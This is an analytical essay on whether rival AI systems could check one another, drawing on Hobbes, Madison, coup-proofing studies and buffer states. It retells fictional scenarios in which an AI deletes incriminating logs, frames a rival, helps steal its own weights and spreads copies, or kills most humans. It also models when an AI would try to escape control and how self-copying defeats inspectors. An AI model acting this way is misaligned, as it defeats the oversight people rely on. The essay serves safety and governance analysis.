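The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power to keep them in awe are at war even when nobody is fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of allies, so nobody is safe. Each person's most reasonable defence is therefore to overpower others before being attacked. Even those who would be content with little must do the same, because they can't survive for long by defence alone.

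Promises don't end this war, since whoever keeps a promise can't be sure the other side will. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". People will keep them only if they expect a punishment greater than what they would gain by breaking them. Suppose a court orders AI system B to give up 40 units of computing power, and B would lose 100 units by defying the order if enforcement succeeds and nothing if it fails. B then does better to obey only if enforcement succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time.

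Hobbes thought small alliances were a poor substitute for a common power. When few people are involved, a small addition of strength to one side can decide the contest, which tempts that side to attack. Allies who defeat a common enemy also tend to fight each other afterward. Both problems would affect a scheme with only two or three AI systems.

Hobbes did allow that kings were an exception. They had no common power above them and faced each other like gladiators with weapons drawn, yet their subjects could still work and prosper. Rivals without a sovereign (a body strong enough to enforce rules on all of them) may therefore reach a tolerable stand-off. But a king's forts protected his subjects, so the exception is reassuring only if some AI system would protect humans in the same way.

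Madison assumed that a common power was needed. He wrote that the framers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He meant the rivalry between the branches to accomplish the second task. Merely setting AI systems against one another copies that second step without first establishing a power that can control them.

### The enforcement dilemma

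Rivalry among AI systems may be unnecessary if humans can enforce rules on all of them, because humans may then be able to forbid dangerous behaviour directly. Without that power, rivalry may be useless, since a report from one system about another may change nothing.

The best way out of this dilemma is to separate strength from knowledge, with humans supplying the force and the rival systems helping them work out where to use it. A government, for example, is far stronger than a tax evader but may not know where the money is. Suppose that humans can switch off any of the world's 10,000 data centres but can search only 100 of them a year. If system B has hidden a copy of itself in one, random searches have a 1 per cent chance of finding it that year. If system A notices strange network traffic and narrows the search to 200 centres, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

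Setting AIs against one another works only if humans can confirm what the rivals tell them. If one AI reports that another has hidden a copy of itself on a particular server, humans can check fairly easily, but a hidden goal is much harder to confirm. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario from early 2026, imagines an American president who orders two AI systems, Elara-3 and Agent-4, to test each other for misalignment. The Department of Energy gives isolated copies of each system the other's complete records, and they run hundreds of tests in a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, and it is correct. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damning evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's. The human scientists find the results ambiguous.

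The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. An enforcer with enough force doesn't need the certainty a criminal court requires, and it could switch off both systems until it knew more. But under that policy, a system that expected to lose would have a reason to accuse its rival, since being switched off would leave it no worse off.

The shutdown also comes too late. Agent-4 has already helped Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and later spreads its weights across the internet. The story is fiction, but it shows how an enforcer could act on a correct accusation and still fail because it couldn't shut down every copy.

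Separating strength from knowledge doesn't require ambitious rivals, because bounded monitors could supply humans with the same information.

### Inspectors who control the chips

AI systems need chips and electricity, and for now humans control both. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty, would let an international agency continuously monitor how declared groups of chips are used. The agency could use on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and heat measurements, and mechanisms built into the chips.

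The agency could also rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to check whether the declarations were true. Suppose that inspectors rerun a random 2 per cent of jobs and that a developer has disguised forbidden training as 100 ordinary ones. The inspectors have an 87 per cent chance of choosing at least one disguised job. If the developer needs only ten disguised jobs, the inspectors' chance falls to 18 per cent.

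An agency that can only stop computers is less of a singleton than an AI system that can run the world, but it could still blackmail a country by threatening to switch off its banks and hospitals. Several national agencies could instead each control the machines on their own territory, much as Madison expected the state and federal governments to control each other. In the long run, humans may be more likely to lose this power than to abuse it, because if AI systems come to run the power stations and chip factories, inspectors may be able to switch off only what those systems allow.

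### Governments

States already have courts, police and armies, and AI companies must obey their laws. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would advance slowly under a "verified slowdown". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the aim is to proceed cautiously for a decade, solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely while keeping the process reversible. The plan would therefore keep several developers under government authority.

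AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make a slowdown technically possible, and that only the political will is missing. That is still a major obstacle. No higher authority could enforce the rules on the two governments, so each would have to watch the other and be ready to respond if it cheated. If cheating took six months to produce a decisive lead, inspectors would have to notice it early enough for the other side to respond. Noticing after one month, for example, would leave five months.

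If two governments can check each other, neither rules the world alone, but each could still become too powerful at home if AI systems replaced its soldiers and officials. IFP, a policy institute that has proposed ways to prepare for automated AI research, warns against creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused.

### A dominant police AI

Another option is to build one aligned AI system that is stronger than all the others and restrict it to stopping them from gaining too much power. Its defenders argue that some concentration of force is unavoidable. If advanced AI makes it easy to design weapons that nobody can defend against, somebody must control every system that can design them. One defender would therefore keep the number of such systems small and share out political control over them, perhaps by having a legislature vote on their priorities.

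A police AI that can defeat all its rivals together is a singleton, even if its job is restricted. A developer confident enough to build it would have little use for rivals except as informants. Madison distrusted the human equivalent, a ruler independent of society who is supposed to protect minorities from the majority. He called this "a precarious security", because such a ruler might side with the majority or turn against both.

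### An enforcer that the rivals design themselves

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the leading American AI system is aligned with its developers and the leading Chinese system is misaligned. Neither trusts the other, so they design a third system, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce a treaty between them, regardless of any later orders or retraining.

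Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI systems. They do this gradually and at the same pace, so neither gains by backing out. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of chips on both sides run the new systems, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war. The stronger American system secures most of the resources in space, and the Chinese system, whose goals don't include China's welfare, takes the rest.

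In the other ending, both systems are misaligned. They present Consensus-1 to their governments as a guarantee of peace, but it inherits their goals and has no rival. It waits until robots have made people unnecessary, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* also ends with Consensus-1. Two misaligned systems have enough weapons to demand three-quarters of space, and the aligned one accepts the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

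Consensus-1 is a singleton in all three endings. How people fare depends on whether an AI system that cares about them helped design it, and on how strong that system was. In the ending where everyone dies, Consensus-1 is the kind of joint successor that Ruthenis expected conspirators to build.

The later scenario compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept so that their neighbours can't rob them. Its author also tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. This is only weak evidence that rivals tend to end up under one enforcer, because the author took the idea from *AI 2027* and admits that a lack of imagination might explain the result.

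Madison predicted something similar for a small society. He thought that if Rhode Island stood alone, its factions would oppress one another so badly that they would soon call for a ruler independent of the people. His remedy was a large republic with so many different groups that an unjust majority would be unlikely to form. A world with two or three dominant AI systems looks more like Rhode Island than like that republic.

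*Treaty-Following AI* describes a less centralised possibility, in which many separate AI agents obey their users unless an instruction would violate a treaty. This avoids a single enforcer, but somebody must still decide what the treaty means. The agents also restrain only themselves, so they don't stop a system built without the restriction.

### Human enforcement in late 2026

By early October 2026, human enforcement was much weaker than most of these proposals would require, and much of it came from the developers themselves. After an agent in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped the run within hours. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported a wider pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. People could evidently still switch off the systems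 they knew about. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, and a company that pauses alone risks falling behind its competitors.

The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit could supply much better information, but they won't be able to enforce the rules unless they can stop a training run or report to somebody who can.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the title of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) suggests. A company that broke it might be embarrassed but would face no legal penalty under the accord itself.

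The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act mainly covers models that companies make available in Europe, so the Commission has much less control over a dangerous model that an American laboratory uses only in-house.

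All of these measures act on companies, which is reasonable while every powerful AI system has an owner whom a court can fine and who can switch the system off. The measures would be of little use against a system that had escaped from its owner.

### Systems that can copy themselves

Courts, elections and prisons suit people partly because each person has one body and can do only so much alone. An AI system that can copy itself may not have these limits. One critic of Madisonian plans for AI concludes that the checks would last only if the other AI systems noticed and stopped every attempt by one of them to expand.

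Hobbes explained why people need a sovereign by contrasting them with bees and ants, which cooperate without one because what is good for each is also good for the group. The interests of copies of one AI system might coincide in the same way. The copies could then form a large and loyal faction without a sovereign, while the humans opposing them would still need laws and police to work together.

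Defenders of a Madisonian system reply that copying has drawbacks. Every copy needs a computer, copies that sell the same service drive down its price, and copies that have different experiences may become rivals that know each other's weaknesses. The first two drawbacks matter only if the copies pay for their computers, so a system that steals servers can ignore them. Rivalry is possible, but the copies that attacked Hugging Face mostly helped one another.

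Copying also weakens punishment, because deleting one copy of an AI system leaves the others free. If investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each escaped copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding all of 100 copies is about 0.6 per cent. Copying undermines voting too, since a system can win by making more copies of itself if each copy gets a vote.

A designer can reduce these problems by applying rules to hardware instead of programs. A ceiling on computing power could cover all copies of a system together, and votes could belong to human owners. Brin's plan to register each system at a known physical place has a similar purpose. But these rules depend on finding the hardware. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and hope that no more than 5 per cent is hidden. If 5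 per cent were hidden and governments shut down nine-tenths of the rest, the hidden machines would make up about a third of the computing power still running. Inspectors would therefore need to find most of the hidden machines before switching off the known ones, which is when a rival's information would be most useful.

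## What happened to rulers with rival armies and to small states between great powers

A ruler facing a military coup may have nobody to send against it, because the army that should stop it is the one in revolt. Many rulers have therefore built a second armed force to hold the first in check, and Clymer and colleagues modelled their AI police force on this practice. Unlike such a ruler, inspectors who want to switch off an AI system can at least send people to the data centre.

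### How a second army protects a ruler

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power there, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examined how they and the Saudi royal family had protected themselves.

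All three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives or members of a trusted tribe or sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one and set up several security agencies that spied on the soldiers and on each other. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and they funded all of these measures.

The parallel army has heavy weapons like the regular army's, but it doesn't take orders from the defence ministry. It has to be strong enough, and close enough, to fight disloyal troops around the few places a coup must capture, but it needn't be able to win a civil war. In the late 1990s Iraq had 18 regular divisions and six Republican Guard divisions, while Syria had nine regular divisions and two parallel ones. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near the borders and put its National Guard between that army and the capital.

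These armies suggest that an AI system could check a much stronger rival if it guarded the right places, such as the controls that cut power to a data centre, whereas Brin wants rival systems to be about equally strong. Guarding such places would help less against an AI system than against tanks, because an AI system may be able to attack the controls from anywhere.

The rulers relied on loyalty as well as rivalry when they chose the second army. Saddam used party files that recorded each member's tribe, and he married two of his daughters to key officials. But loyal people are scarce. Asad's sect, the Alawites, made up 12 per cent of Syrians. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, they would number 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. Keeping order in an internal conflict can take 20 per 1,000. Coup-proofing therefore starts with a group the ruler already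 trusts, which the boldest plans for rival AI systems do not have.

An army organised to prevent coups fights badly against outsiders. Neither Saddam's regime nor Asad's fell to a coup, but an American-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003 and rebels overthrew Asad's son in 2024. AI systems that spend their effort watching each other could likewise be at a disadvantage against a system outside the scheme.

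### Fewer successful coups, but no fewer attempts

Three regimes that survived can't show how often the method fails. The political scientist Erica De Bruin criticizes many earlier studies for the same reason. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) includes rulers who fell as well as those who survived, and uses more than 2,200 sources to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She calls the use of a second force against the army "counterbalancing".

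*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with a second armed force. It tested two possible explanations on 16 cases, 12 failed coups and four successful ones. The first is that commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they can't plan a coup together. The second is that members of the second force expect the new regime to demote or disband them, so they fight. The cases mostly supported the second explanation.

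This is the best historical support for the proposal. It suggests that a checking AI could resist its rival without caring about humans, because it didn't trust the rival to treat it well afterwards. But the plotters in these cases could not prove that they would keep their promises. If AI systems find a way to prove this, as Yudkowsky expects of superintelligences, that reason for resisting disappears.

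Counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year, apparently because soldiers resent losing money and status to a competitor. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard, and the army overthrew him in 1966. Modibo Keïta of Mali relied on a popular militia and was overthrown in 1968. But the governments of Cuba and Sierra Leone created militarised police forces and survived.

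The kind of force seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, new militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. That doesn't make guards safe, as Ghana's case shows. Armed counterweights also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but its 1965 coup led to war.

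De Bruin acknowledges that cause and effect could run the other way, since a ruler who already expects a coup is more likely to create a new force. Gutmann, who reviewed the book, wanted to see whether the result on coup success would hold if counterbalancing were measured in other ways. His own research had left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that the best defence depends on whether the plotters are senior commanders or lower-ranking combat officers.

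*The Myth of Coup-proofing* is more sceptical. Coups became rarer in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, but the risk of a ruler losing power in one stayed high however long he had ruled. Similarly, several quiet years wouldn't be good evidence that rival AI systems would no longer try to take over.

### Introducing a new rival

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a ruler faces a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 2 per cent. A second army cuts the success rate to one third but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The risk rises to about 2.7 per cent that year, then falls to 1.3 per cent a year. The lower risk in the second year offsets the higher risk in the first, so the ruler gains overall only from the third year on.

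An AI system might react to a new rival in the same way, even if it felt no resentment. Suppose system A thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of escaping human control today and expects a 60 per cent chance next year, so it does best to wait. If A learns that system B will soon start watching it and will cut its chance to 10 per cent, it does best to try at once. Humans then face a 30 per cent chance that A escapes, which is better than the 60 per cent they would have faced without B but much worse than the 10 per cent they hoped for.

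They could avoid this by restricting A before it learns about B. If they first cut A's chance of escape to 5 per cent, it has no reason to hurry. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) similarly treats timing as essential to counterbalancing, because the army may retaliate. They should therefore introduce a rival while the existing system is still weak, and B should be fully working before it takes over any of A's duties.

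AI developers release new models every few months, far more often than rulers create new armies. If each new model or major upgrade counted as a new force, a scheme that relies on AI systems to check one another might never get past its dangerous first year.

### Small states between strong rivals

A ruler with two armies still commands both, at least officially. Humans who lost control of AI systems would be more like a weak country between two strong ones, with no higher authority to enforce a treaty.

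A small country between two rival powers is called a buffer state. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that the rivalry endangers such a state, even though neither rival wants the other to have it. Suppose that the rivals have 50 units of strength each and the buffer has 10. Both might be content to leave it alone, but each fears that the other will seize it and gain a lead of 60 to 50, and neither can credibly promise not to. Each therefore has a reason to seize it first.

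In the earlier scenario, humans were in danger after A had beaten B and no longer needed their help. Fazal's argument implies that humans could be in danger while A and B are still evenly matched, because A may want the humans' power stations mainly to keep B from getting them.

Fazal tested the argument with event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates what makes an event more likely at a given time. After allowing for power and alliances, she found that buffer states were still significantly more likely to die than other states. Her 2007 book, *State Death*, extends the study to two centuries of invasion and occupation. It exempts from the argument only rare cases in which something limits the neighbours' resources or incentives to invade. About half of the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, though some, such as the small German and Italian states, became part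 of a larger nation.

Other researchers have questioned the explanation and the definitions, but the main finding, that buffer states are more likely to die, has held up fairly well. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's *When States Die* (2012) examines territorial as well as geographical routes to state death, and Lemke's *How States Die* redefines both the state and its death. Buffers are also more likely to die in a wider population that includes unrecognised states. Territorial disputes don't seem to explain the pattern, but buffers die more often partly because they lose more wars.

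### The partitions of Poland

In the 1760s Poland was a large but weak country between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed enough to consider fighting to stop Russia from expanding. Frederick II of Prussia favoured settling the dispute with Polish land. In 1772 all three powers took some, which rewarded Russia while letting the other two keep pace. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory, although it had not been at war with any of them.

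Poland then tried to use the rivalry between its neighbours. In 1790 it allied with Prussia, which promised to help if another power attacked. When Russia invaded in 1792, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. After a Polish uprising in 1794, the three powers divided what was left in 1795, and Poland was not independent again until 1918.

The balance of power held throughout, in that none of the three powers came to dominate the others, but they kept it by dividing Poland. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple systems would treat humans as those powers treated Poland. Prussia's change of sides shows that an alliance with one rival may be worth little when the other rival can offer that ally a share.

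### Small states that survived

Some buffer states have done better. Siam (now Thailand) lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave central Siam independent because each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Siam survived but lost outlying territory to both. The European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. When Germany broke the guarantee in 1914, Britain went to war over it, and Belgium recovered its independence in 1918.

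Rivalry can also protect groups that govern territory inside somebody else's state, since they are less likely to lose it when that state has rivals abroad. Outright conquest has almost stopped since 1945, which Fazal links to changing norms.

None of these protections would carry over easily to AI systems. Britain and France wanted distance between their armies, but humans wouldn't physically separate two AI systems that share networks. Belgium needed a strong guarantor with its own reasons to keep Germany away from the Channel coast. A norm against conquest might help, if powerful AI systems accepted it and were willing to punish those that didn't.

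### How often rivals stop one power from dominating

At least none of Poland's neighbours conquered the others. Theories of the balance of power predict that this is the usual outcome, because states combine against any power that threatens to dominate them. Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, so Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked at other times and places in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. In eight case studies that together cover more than 2,000 years, they found no general tendency for systems of states to stay balanced.

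In ancient China, rivalry between states failed to protect the weaker ones. The state of Qin faced six major rivals, which sometimes allied against it. Qin broke up these alliances with separate deals and bribes, then conquered all six states between 230 and 221 BC.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) asked in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory* whether this study had refuted the theory. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva review of four books on the subject, argues that the theory's stronger versions can't survive the evidence, but that a weaker one might, in which states worry about one another's power but don't necessarily end up balanced. Qin's rivals knew about the threat for decades, and failed because each could gain by letting the others do the fighting. AI systems might notice a rival's growth much sooner than ancient rulers did, but earlier warning alone wouldn't remove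 that incentive.

### How far the comparison holds

Some differences between AI systems and armies favour the proposal. Developers can pause an AI system, copy it and see how the copy behaves in a thousand invented coups, which a ruler can't do with a general, although the system may realise that they are testing it. They can also control the resources it needs to act, such as computing power. The Saudi air force often limits the fuel for training flights so that its pilots can't go far, and developers could limit computing power more strictly.

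The ability to copy AI systems has mixed effects. Asad could not create more Alawites to serve as loyal guards. A developer with one trustworthy AI system could copy it to create as many guards as there were computers to run, but an untrustworthy system could multiply just as easily.

Rulers also understand their generals better than anyone understands an AI system. They know that a general fears prison, wants his children to do well and will probably feel some loyalty to his relatives. Saddam's files and marriages relied on those motives. An AI system might not fear deletion, and it has no family, so a designer would have to create a reason for loyalty and then find out whether the system had it.

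Compared with these cases, the proposal's main weakness is that people may be less likely to survive if the checks fail. Officers who seize power need farmers, taxpayers and recruits, and the powers that divided Poland wanted its people as well as its land. Most people survived Syria's 15 coups and Poland's three partitions. An AI system that could run its own farms, factories and power stations would not need the people it had conquered in this way.
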